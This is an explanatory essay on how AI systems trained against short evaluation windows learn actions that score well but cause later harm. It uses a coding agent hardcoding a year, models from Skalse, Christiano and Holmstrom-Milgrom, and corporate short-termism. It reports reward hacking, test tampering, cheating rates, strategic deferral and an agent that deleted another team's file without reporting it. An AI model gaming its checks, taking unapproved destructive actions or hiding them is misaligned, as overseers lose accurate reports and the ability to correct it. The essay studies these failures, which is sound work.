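# AI systems that look successful when evaluated and impose costs later

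## What it means for a cost to fall outside the evaluation

Developers train and test AI systems by measuring results, such as whether a program passes its tests, a reader rates an answer highly, or a viewer clicks on a video. Every such measurement stops at some point, and some harms appear only afterwards. A system that learns from these measurements can therefore learn actions that score well but cause trouble later, even if nobody wanted that. Short-termism in companies is a similar problem, where a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit cuts research that would have paid off in five years.

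Suppose a company's billing program prints 2025 on its invoices in March 2026. The company asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to fix the fault. The agent should make the program read the year from the computer's clock, but it replaces the faulty calculation with the number 2026. An automated test then prints an invoice and compares its year with the clock. This test and all the others pass, so the task counts as a success, and the program runs correctly for the rest of the year. On 1 January 2027 it misdates every invoice. The same test would fail that day, but it is no longer being used to score the agent's work.

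The agent's *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses its actions. Training shapes the policy through a *reward*, a number given to each attempt. For coding agents, the number usually comes from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard arrangement. Developers take a public software project as it stood at some past date, give the model a description of a fault that somebody later fixed, and run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The model gets the reward if its code passes. This is *outcome-based training*, which rewards a system for measured results, whatever steps produced them. It is convenient because no human has to judge the work, but code with the year typed in gets the same reward as code that reads the year from the clock, as long as both pass.

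A chatbot's answers can seldom be checked by running a test, so developers rely heavily on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. People typically rate an answer once they have read it, which may be long before anyone acts on it.

Both cases have an *evaluation window*, the period during which an action's effects can still change its score. For the billing program, it closes when the tests finish, perhaps a few minutes after the edit. A *late cost* is a harm that an action causes but that appears only after the action's evaluation window has closed. Whether a cost is late depends more on how the action is scored than on how much time has passed. If the developers had run the tests with the clock set forward to 2027, the typed-in year would have failed the tests in March. A programmer who read the edited line could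 also have predicted the problem, and the agent would have lost marks if that programmer's opinion had been part of the score.

The failure occurs only if an action has an early gain and a late cost, the score becomes final before the cost appears, and agents are trained or selected on that score. If typing in the year broke some other test, the agent would gain nothing from it. If the company held back the score until February, the edit would count as a failure. If nobody trained or selected agents on the score, the company would be misinformed about one repair, but the next repair would be no more likely to contain a typed-in year.

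Optimization can turn a single bad repair into a habit without anyone noticing what the habit is. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless example. OpenAI built a scoring model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and that model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned goblins more often, OpenAI used their text to train further models, and several versions ended up with what looked like an obsession that nobody had asked for. A typed-in year could spread in the same way, and how strongly training reinforced it would depend on how much more often it passes than the better repair does.

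### Failures that look similar

An ordinary mistake can also surface late. Suppose the agent reads the clock properly but gets the leap year rule wrong, and the program fails in February 2028. The mistake didn't raise the agent's score, since the correct rule would have passed just as often, so training did not make it more common. It is hard to distinguish this mistake from the typed-in year by looking at one program. Tests filter out faults that show early, so the faults left in any accepted program are mostly ones that show late, with or without training. It is more informative to compare programs, for instance by checking whether late faults become more frequent as training on a short-window score continues.

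Tampering with the test is another matter. An agent that rewrites the test so that it always passes leaves the invoices wrong there and then, and a closer look the same afternoon would reveal it. The same holds for some subtler shortcuts. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents prediction tasks with a planted flaw in the data. In one of them each record belongs to some entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

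target = learnable signal + entity offset + noise.

Each entity has a fixed offset that can't be determined from the record's features. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can average an entity's known values and look up the answer. This lookup is useless on a held-out set with new entities. The held-out records exist from the start, so a developer could discover the failure the same day by scoring the agent on them. By contrast, testing the program with the typed-in year more thoroughly on today's date would find nothing.

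Some side effects would be missing from the score no matter how long the evaluation ran. In one scenario from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, an agent was assigned to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan caught this because it had set out to look for it. A score that counted only the freed space would have missed the other team's loss, and the remedy is to measure something else rather than extend the evaluation.

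These categories can overlap. For example, a side effect that takes months to develop falls outside the score both because it is a side effect and because it appears late. The distinctions are still useful because each failure requires a different fix.

### Reward hacking, and how common it is

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Tampering with a test is the clearest example. The typed-in year also fits this definition, because the company wanted a program that dates its invoices correctly and got one that does so only until December. So a late-cost failure that training has favoured is a kind of reward hacking in which the success looks genuine when it is scored.

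The formal definition dates from 2022, when Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared two reward functions: the true one, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what the designer measures. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

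When a cost falls outside the evaluation, some change of policy would raise the score and lower the real value. This does not imply that any system ever makes that change.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the score leaves out only the kitchen, then whenever one set of clean rooms scores higher than another, the owner likes it at least as well. If the score counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the second result. They conclude from such cases that, roughly, a score can safely omit details as long as the omitted details, taken together, do not outweigh any single detail it keeps.

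A score leaves out costs that arrive after the evaluation ends. Ending an evaluation in March is therefore safe only if everything that happens after March matters less than the smallest difference the score records. This is clearly false for a billing program that passes its test and then misdates invoices for a year, because the misdated invoices matter far more than the passed test.

When both repairs pass, their scores tie, but the definition requires a strict difference. That difference appears over many tasks, because reading the clock involves more of the program than typing in a number and so has more chances to break something. If the quick edit passes in 95 tasks out of 100 and the sound one in 90 (invented figures), the policy of typing in the year has the higher average score but the lower real value, so the pair is hackable.

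Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, every pair of differing reward functions contains such a reversal, apart from trivial cases. The definition of hackability is a poor guide to practice because the proof shows that a reversal nearly always exists, but not how often training leads to one.

Measured rates of cheating in 2026 vary widely with the model and the task. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% of runs by Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest figure. The margins are wide (for Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), and Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Prasad and colleagues gave seven somewhat older agents tasks baited with shortcuts. Judges classed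 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and a prompt that warned against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same agent software. Gui saw few attempts to cheat on easy problems and many on hard ones. Rogero reports that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. None of these figures is a rate for everyday use, because several of the tests use unusually hard or deliberately tempting tasks. The figures also mostly cover cheating that an inspector could have found at the time of the evaluation.

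### Why delay matters for correction

Developers can tolerate a good deal of misbehaviour if they discover it quickly. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out when retraining alone is enough. He called a situation *low-stakes* if no small set of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period long enough to gather new data and retrain the system. This excludes, among other things, a system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Under this assumption, a system may behave badly in new situations, but developers train it on the decisions it faced, and its behaviour improves before the errors cause much total harm.

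Christiano expressed the goal as a limit on the total loss. Compared with a system that always did what its developers wanted, the real system should fall short by no more than

O(ρk√T).

Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, the latency k is the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The O means "up to a constant factor". The square root makes the limit reassuring, because when the number of decisions quadruples, the limit on the total loss only doubles and the limit on the loss per decision halves. With enough decisions, the loss per decision becomes as small as one likes. The result is proved only for convex problems, in which gradual improvement cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Neural networks can get stuck in this way, but Christiano gave reasons, though not a proof, to expect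 a similar result for them.

Late costs increase k. Christiano defines k to cover the time it takes to train on data that already exist, but if a fault takes a year to show, developers must first wait a year for the data, so the latency is at least a year. Suppose an agent makes 100 repairs a day and the constant factor is one. Even without retraining, the loss cannot exceed ρT, the total if every decision went as badly as possible. The ceiling ρk√T is lower than this only once T exceeds k². If faults come to light after a day, k is 100, and the ceiling falls below ρT after 10,000 repairs, or 100 days. If they come to light after a year, k is 36,500, and the agent would have to make about 1.3 billion repairs, which would take some 36,500 years. The guarantee is therefore weak, although it covers the worst case and actual losses could be far smaller.

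The billing example has the same structure on a smaller scale. Between March and December the agent makes roughly 30,000 repairs. If one in ten contains a typed-in year, 3,000 programs fail on the same morning, and until then none of them produces any data that training could use to correct the habit. Christiano's limit is informative only when ρk, the damage that can build up before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. A long delay can make ρk too large even when each decision, like each repair here, can do only a little damage.

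Christiano's argument starts by supposing that developers can compute the value of each decision exactly. He granted that they cannot, because the best choice may depend on facts about which feedback arrives only years later. He therefore proposed the weaker goal of doing as well as the ideal system in expectation, given what one believes at the time. This is reasonable, but the reward must then include somebody's forecast of the late costs, and the forecast may be wrong in just the cases where those costs are hardest to see. Developers could instead wait for the real outcome, but then someone has to trace a failure in January back to an edit made the previous March, and the delay has no upper limit if nobody does.

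All this is true whether or not the agent knows what will happen in January. *Deferral* is the general term for choosing, or being selected for, actions whose costs fall after the evaluation window. In *unforeseeing deferral*, the system does not represent the later cost, and training favoured the action only because it scored well. In *strategic deferral*, the system predicts the later cost and acts because that cost will fall outside the window. Either could lead the agent to type in 2026, so telling them apart requires testing what the agent predicts and whether that prediction changes what it does.

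## How a short evaluation window selects for late costs

How much harm unforeseeing deferral does depends on how early and late effects go together among the actions a system could take.

Write the total value of an action as

V = E + L,

where E is the part that arrives inside the evaluation window and L the part that arrives after it. L can be positive or negative, and a late cost is a negative L. Training rewards E alone.

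### Choosing on early value

Suppose a developer draws n candidate actions at random, scores each on E and keeps the best. Real training is more complicated, but it also makes high-scoring actions more common. Let E and L be jointly normal with mean 0 and standard deviations σE = 1 and σL = 3, so that actions differ more in their late effects than in their early ones. If the correlation between E and L is r, an action with early value E has, on average, the late value

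r(σL/σE)E.

With r = −0.5, each point of early value brings 1.5 points of late cost. The best of 16 draws has an average E of 1.77, and the best of 100 has 2.51. The average results for three correlations are:

| Correlation r | Candidates n | E | L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 | +1.77 | −2.65 | −0.88 |
| −0.5 | 100 | +2.51 | −3.76 | −1.25 |
| −0.2 | 16 | +1.77 | −1.06 | +0.71 |
| −0.2 | 100 | +2.51 | −1.50 | +1.00 |
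| 0 | 16 | +1.77 | 0 | +1.77 |
| 0 | 100 | +2.51 | 0 | +2.51 |

A short window does no harm by itself. When r is 0, choosing on E leaves the late effect to chance, and the developer keeps the whole early gain. A mildly negative correlation eats up part of the gain. Selection makes things worse than a random choice only when

r < −σE/σL,

which here means below −1/3. If early effects vary at least as much as late ones, no correlation is negative enough, because r cannot go below −1.

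The harm is also hard to see in single cases. With r = −0.5 and 16 candidates, the chosen action still has a positive total value about 37% of the time, so a developer who followed up on two or three chosen actions might well find nothing wrong.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derived a general formula for normally distributed goals and measures, which gives the same slope of −0.5 for this example. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They also proved that pushing up the measure keeps improving the goal whenever the goal has a higher variance than the gap between the two. That proof doesn't cover this example, because the goal V has a variance of 7 and the gap L has a variance of 9.

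All of this assumes normal tails, meaning that extreme values are rare and E and L are related in the same way at the extremes as in the middle. If E and L are instead unrelated for nearly all actions, but one action in a thousand is a shortcut with E = +5 and L = −50, the overall correlation is only about −0.07, which counts as harmless under the rule above. The best of 16 candidates is worth about +1.0 on average, but the best of 100 is worth about −2.0. With 10,000 candidates, the developer almost certainly picks a shortcut and ends up near −45. A small trial would therefore make selection look beneficial even though selecting from many more candidates would be disastrous.

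El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved such results when the gap between measure and goal is independent of the goal. If the gap is normal, the measure's usefulness among the top scorers declines extremely slowly. If the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated at the top. With such a tail, they warn, even a measure that correlates at 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting less than the top 14%. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption and constructed a heavy-tailed case in which the goal falls towards its minimum. Nobody knows which kind of tail the late costs of AI actions have.

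### Correlation across actions, not across users

The r in this model compares the actions open to one system. It is easy to confuse with a correlation across users, which can have the opposite sign. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a subscription streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more and are less likely to cancel, so viewing and retention are positively correlated across users. But a change to the service could raise total viewing and lower retention if it greatly increased viewing among subscribers who would hardly ever cancel and slightly reduced it among those likely to leave.

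Medical statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves an early marker but later proves harmful (*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, 2026). According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), this can happen even when the marker and the outcome are strongly correlated. The useful quantity is how the early and late *effects* of many different interventions vary together, and *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for estimating it from a company's past experiments.

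The best evidence on whether long-run effects usually reverse short-run ones is fairly reassuring. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them did not think that product changes commonly have good short-run effects and bad long-run ones, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 experiments, Netflix would have made the same decision about launching a change after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants did name exceptions, including changes to how a platform judges the quality of content, and games that take so much money from players that they leave.

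This suggests that r is seldom negative enough to do damage among ordinary product changes. I doubt it settles the matter for trained systems. Two months is short, and the agreement between launch decisions includes cases where both were "no". The platforms were measuring their own long-term business results, so both measurements could miss a cost that falls on somebody else. More importantly, people proposed these changes, presumably hoping they would last, whereas training favours anything that raises the score. And if one change in a thousand were a shortcut like the one above, there would be about an 82% chance that 200 experiments included none.

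### Limited effort

E and L are often opposed because both draw on the same limited effort. A coding agent has limited time and text for each task, so spending more on getting the tests to pass leaves less for finding out how the rest of the program uses the date.

This argument applies to actions that differ in how they divide effort. Actions can also differ in skill, and a better programmer may write code that passes more tests and lasts longer. Differences in skill raise r, while differences in allocation lower it. Training can raise the score through either skill or allocation, but when skill becomes hard to improve, shifting effort towards whatever the score measures may be the easiest way left to raise it.

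The standard economic treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and finds each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the last. The employer benefits from the work but has only noisy measures of performance, and for some tasks none at all. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance.

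Take two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first. The worker puts effort into it until one more unit costs as much as it pays, so a higher α means more of it. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which a unit of effort on the first task raises the cost of further effort on the second, and C₂₂ the amount by which effort on the second task raises its own further cost. Each extra unit of measured work then displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best rate of pay is

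α = B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer. Suppose B₁ is 4 and every two units of measured work displace one unit of the other kind. If B₂ is 6, the employer should pay a rate of 1 instead of 4. If B₂ is 10, the rate is −1, and the employer should actually discourage the measured work. But if effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should be above 4. The formula therefore doesn't say that measuring one task always hurts the other. Everything turns on whether the two compete.

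In Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor finds an hour spent on either equally burdensome, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, provided the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work for it and divide that work as the homeowner asks.

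Another of their cases is very close to E + L. A worker uses a machine to make goods for sale now, and can also look after the machine, whose later value nobody can measure well. If the firm owns the machine, paying by output leads the worker to neglect it, so a fixed wage is best. An independent contractor who owns the machine bears the later loss from neglecting it, so tying pay strongly to output does less damage.

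Neither solution carries over easily to AI training. The billing agent owns nothing that loses value in January. A fixed wage would mean giving every attempt the same reward, and the agent would learn nothing from it. The nearest equivalent is to train less hard on the score and rely on whatever good habits the model already has. Another difference is that the worker in the economic model understands the trade-off, as do the managers in Jeremy Stein's model of corporate short-termism, whereas selection on E can shift effort in the same way in a system that has no representation of the later cost.

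### When optimization continues

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker stops when further effort is no longer worthwhile, which leaves open what happens to the unmeasured part of the work if optimization continues. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared designing rewards to drafting contracts, since both require people to put what they want into terms that leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a model that gives a definite answer.

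Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. The attributes share a constraint, such as limited time or money, so at the limit more of one requires less of another. Each attribute also has a floor. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that leaves out at least one attribute, and the robot optimizes it completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, because the robot could otherwise give up a little of that attribute to gain a little of one in the objective.

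Hitting the floor is not always disastrous, but the loss can be arbitrarily large if the floor is low enough and if, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if each attribute adds less value per unit of resources the more of it there is.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below zero (the starting values and the floor are invented). The objective is then 2 and the total value 16. As the system shifts resources, all four can reach 5, which raises the objective to 10 and the total to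 20, its maximum. Optimization continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Someone who watched only the objective would have seen it improve steadily to 14.1, but the total has also ended at 14.1, below its starting value.

If the omitted attributes are the ones that show up late, this is the E + L problem again, but it also explains how training on a short window can help for a while before it hurts. Real training may stop before it starts to hurt, and real attributes can support each other in ways the model rules out. For example, clear code is often easier both to get through the tests and to maintain.

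Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could hold the omitted attributes constant, if it is able to, or the person could regularly revise the objective so that it always covers what she currently cares about most. In their model, revision works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. She must also be able to see the current state of every attribute, and a late cost prevents this. Late costs weaken the guarantee for low-stakes settings in a similar way.

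### Evaluation coverage and tools

A preprint from March 2026 applies the multitask model directly to AI evaluation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, suppose that the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers K, and that the agent has limited resources to spread over them. They describe its behaviour as if it gave each scored dimension the weight

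λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × (true weight),

and each unscored one only (1 − λ) × (true weight). The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives the agent, as opposed to what the designer really wants. They prove that the unscored dimensions never get more effort than they should and, in the standard case, get less. For instance, take two equally important dimensions, only one of them scored, with equal reward and true weights, λ = 0.8 and quality equal to the square root of effort. The unscored dimension then gets about 4% of the effort instead of half, and total quality is 83% of the best achievable. That is a shortfall from an ideal. It does not mean that training made the agent worse than it was before.

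Their more striking claim is that coverage shrinks towards zero as agents gain tools, such as a browser, a database or a mail program. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (is the agent using it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools and a fraction α of interacting pairs,

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2.

The number of pairs of tools grows with the square of the number of tools, T. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers, K/N, must fall toward zero as T grows. Suppose one pair in five interacts and developers can run three checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 dimensions (one per tool and one per interacting pair), so 30 checks are more than enough. With 100 tools, 300 checks cover about 28% of 1,090 dimensions, and with 1,000 tools, coverage is about 3%.

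The arithmetic is right, but Wang and Huang assume the quadratic growth instead of deriving it. They defend it by ruling out the case where no tools interact, but growth could still be slower than quadratic when some do. For example, if each tool interacts with five others, however many tools there are, N grows only in proportion to T, and three checks per tool always cover 86% of the dimensions.

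Their way of counting coverage is also doubtful. They treat a single overall score as one dimension because it is one number, and conclude that its coverage is 1/N. But if that number were the designer's true valuation of the whole result, an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly, with K equal to 1. Coverage should depend on whether the score changes with the things the designer cares about, and an end-to-end test can respond to many interactions that nobody has listed. The test still misses whatever happens after it ends, so for late costs its length matters more than the number of scores it produces.

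Lower coverage does not by itself mean worse distortion. Wang and Huang cite their first result to say that it does, but that result establishes only that some shortfall exists. In the square-root example with many equally important dimensions, the agent achieves 83% of the best possible quality at 50% coverage, 76% at 10% and 93% at 1%. The shortfall shrinks at 1% because few scored dimensions are left to pull effort away. If the total reward stays the same and is concentrated on the dimensions that remain scored, the figures are 78%, 38% and 12%. So their claim holds under one plausible assumption about rewards but not under another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that correlated dimensions weaken the effect, and they propose giving one model larger and larger sets of tools and checking the quality of what the score leaves out. Until somebody runs that experiment, the claim that more tools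 bring more hacking is a reasonable hypothesis.

### Cut-offs and discounting

A window that closes differs from *discounting*, a common reinforcement learning technique that gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward k steps ahead has weight 0.99ᵏ. These weights sum to 100, so people speak of an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

If costs are discounted by 1% per step, one that arrives after 500 steps still has a weight of about 0.7%, so it outweighs an immediate gain if it is more than about 152 times as large. An evaluation with a cut-off ignores any cost that arrives later, however large. It can also reward a short delay more than discounting does, because moving a cost from just before the cut-off to just after removes it from the score, while a one-step delay under discounting reduces its weight by only 1%.

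Discounting later costs less heavily doesn't help when the evaluation ends before those costs arise. Suppose a coding agent makes a repair in March by typing the year into the code, and the code fails in January. A step for a coding agent is typically a command or an edit, and the repair task has no steps between March and January. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 would therefore leave the repair's score unchanged.

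### Learned rewards that predict later effects

A score that becomes final early can still reflect later effects. Many developers use a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how good an action is, and its prediction can include an estimate of L. In the example with r = −0.5, even a reward model that captured only the average relation between E and L would avoid the harm. It would give the highest score to the candidate with the lowest E, and the top-scoring candidate of 16 would be worth +0.88 instead of −0.88. If the model also predicted half of the remaining variation in L, the figure would be +3.36, and if it predicted all of it, +4.67.

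A reward model can account for a later effect only if something visible inside the window indicates it. In the billing example, the model would need the edited line as input as well as the test result. The developers also need examples in which somebody observed the late outcome or predicted it well, and the relation between the visible sign and the later effect must hold for the new actions as it did for the old ones.

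Online platforms have tried for years to predict long-run outcomes from short-run measurements, using a *surrogate index*. Many of the experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues doubted the assumptions behind indices learned from ordinary user data, although two organizations found that such an index led to much the same launch decisions as the actual long-run outcome. In a 21-month experiment on the amount of advertising on the music service Pandora, several methods based on ordinary data gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

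Learning from past experiments is safer, and both *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) and Bibaut and colleagues take this approach. In Bibaut and colleagues' linear model, past experiments give an unbiased prediction of a change's late effect if all of that effect passes through the early measurements. Otherwise, the method recovers at best the part that does. When each experiment has only a weak effect, simply correlating the estimated early and late effects gives a biased answer because of noise, and adding more experiments of the same size does not remove the bias.

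A system trained against a reward model drifts towards actions that the model overrates, and these may look quite unlike the examples the model learned from. A platform comparing two versions of a page has this problem to a much smaller degree. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) try to guard against a misleading score by training the agent for the worst score that still has a given correlation with the true reward. They report better worst-case results than an earlier method. But to set that correlation for late costs, developers would first have to wait for the late outcomes of at least some actions.

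## Human cases: earnings management and teaching for this term's exam

Companies and universities also judge work before all its effects have appeared. A company reports its profit soon after the year ends, and a professor's students take their exam at the end of term, but the benefits of a research project or a well-taught concept may take years to emerge. Economists have studied what happened after some managers' and teachers' results were final. Their findings help show which part of the problem requires foresight and which part doesn't.

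### Changing the accounts or changing the business

Managers have two ways to push this year's reported profit towards a target. The first, *accrual manipulation*, changes the accounts but not how the business operates. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million, and its manager expects never to collect 5% of it. The accounts should include a loss of $500,000. If the manager enters 2% instead, this year's profit is $300,000 higher, and the remaining $300,000 loss appears next year when the customers fail to pay.

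*Real earnings management* means changing actual business decisions, such as cutting research, to raise this period's reported profit. Kellogg Insight's *Discounted Diapers and Stockpiles of Soup* describes Craig Chapman and Thomas Steenburgh's finding that soup makers discount their products to improve earnings at the end of a reporting period. Shoppers who stock up in December have less reason to buy soup in January.

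The two methods differ much as rewriting a test differs from typing in the year. An auditor could find the optimistic estimate straight away by going through the unpaid bills. After a research cut, the accounts are accurate, but the company loses a product it might have sold five years later. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, notes that an earlier study of American enforcement actions over inflated earnings lists none that began with a decision about prices, production or discretionary spending. Managers also can't rely on accounting adjustments alone, because if they wait for the year-end figures and find a gap too large for adjustments to close, it is too late to change what the company did that year.

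### Stein's model: deferral without deception

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers may damage a company to raise its share price even when investors see through the inflated profits. Many economists used to doubt this. They reasoned that investors know managers like to report high profits and would not be fooled, so managers would give up trying.

A two-year version with invented numbers shows why. An owner-manager holds all the shares of a company that should earn $100 million this year and $100 million next year, and then close. It pays out each year's profit as a dividend. After this year's report the owner will sell a fifth of the shares. Interest is zero. The owner can secretly move b million dollars of profit into this year, for instance by neglecting customers, and next year's profit then falls by

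c(b) = b + b²/20.

Moving $4 million forward therefore costs $4.8 million later. Investors use this year's profit to forecast next year's, and they raise their forecast by 60 cents for every extra dollar they believe the company has really earned.

When the owner moves the first dollar of profit from next year into this year, this year's dividend rises by a dollar. The company's market value rises by 60 cents, of which the owner receives a fifth, or 12 cents, for a total gain of $1.12. Next year's profit falls by about a dollar, but the owner will hold only four-fifths of the shares by then and so loses about 80 cents. Each further dollar moved reduces next year's profit by more. At $4 million, the reduction reaches $1.40 for each extra dollar, and the owner stops there because four-fifths of that is $1.12, which equals the gain.

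Investors can do this sum too. If they expect the owner to move $4 million, they read a report of $104 million as $100 million, forecast $95.2 million for next year, and pay exactly what the shares are worth. The owner's total income in each case, in millions of dollars, is:

| | Investors expect an honest report | Investors expect $4 million of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner reports honestly | 200.00 | 198.56 |
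| Owner moves $4 million | 200.64 | 199.20 |

Inflating the report pays the owner $0.64 million more than honesty, whatever investors expect. In the right-hand column, where investors expect inflation, an honest report of $100 million looks like real earnings of $96 million. Investors cut their forecast of underlying profit to $97.6 million, subtract the $4.8 million cost that they wrongly think is coming, and value the company at $92.8 million. So the owner inflates and investors expect it, which is the outcome in the bottom right-hand corner. The buyers lose nothing, since they paid a fair price. The owner loses $0.8 million compared with what they would get if everyone could count on honest reports, but cannot bring that about alone. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

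In Stein's own model the company lives on indefinitely, and the manager keeps moving profit forward until

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r].

Here c′(b) is what one more dollar today costs next year, r is the return that shareholders require, π is the fraction of shares the manager sells, and α₀ is the weight investors give to this year's profit when they forecast later ones. With r = 10%, π = 0.2 and α₀ = 0.6, the manager is willing to give up $3.03 next year for one more dollar now, although giving up more than $1.10 lowers the company's value. The figure is much higher than in the two-year example because good profits now raise the forecast for every later year, not just one.

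The weight α₀ depends on k, the variance of lasting changes in profit divided by the variance of passing ones:

α₀ = √(k + k²/4) − k/2.

If k is 0.9, α₀ is 0.6. If k is 0.01, so that nearly all movement in profit is noise, α₀ drops to about 0.1 and the manager stops at $1.64. Stein uses this to explain why young technology companies can report losses for years without much pressure from investors. Their current earnings contain little information about a product that does not exist yet.

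The model depends on investors being unable to see how much profit the manager has moved. They can see whether a company has built a factory, but they can't easily tell whether it gave its clients less attention or set prices so high that it failed to win customers who would have stayed for years.

### Evidence from companies

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. The executives would also rather take economic actions that might do long-term harm than make accounting choices that the rules allow. In Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's working paper (2004), the same 78% "would give up" economic value, which could describe willingness rather than past conduct. Neither version indicates how much value was at stake.

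Company accounts provide a check on what executives say. Roychowdhury looked at 21,758 company-years (one company in one year) from 1987 to 2001 and singled out the 503 with profits between zero and 0.5% of assets, where companies that have struggled to avoid reporting a loss are likely to land. He estimated normal spending from sales in each industry and year, and allowed for size, growth prospects and profitability. Spending on research, advertising and overheads was lower in the 503 suspect cases than in the rest by 5.91% of assets, a large difference given that the median company spends about 37%. Production costs were higher by 4.97% of assets, against a median of about 79%.

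A company can raise its reported profit by spending more on production. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a year. If it makes 100,000 units, its accounts include $10 of those costs in the cost of each unit, and if it makes 125,000, they include $8. A company that sells 100,000 units either way reports $200,000 less in costs if it makes 125,000, even though it has spent more money and has 25,000 unsold units to store.

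Companies with tiny profits may just be having a bad year, and a company in trouble might cut its prices and advertising for good reasons. Roychowdhury's best answer is that these companies' production costs were also well above those of companies reporting small losses. Bad business conditions could explain this only if they were worse for companies that just made a profit than for those with small losses.

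*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) studies another target, the profit that stock market analysts forecast. In data on about 1,500 American companies from 1990 to 2018, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 7.5 points. Growth in new patents over the next four years was 23% lower. These differences are better read as signs that companies cut research to meet the forecast. Terry does not claim that meeting it caused them, because companies partly choose whether they meet it.

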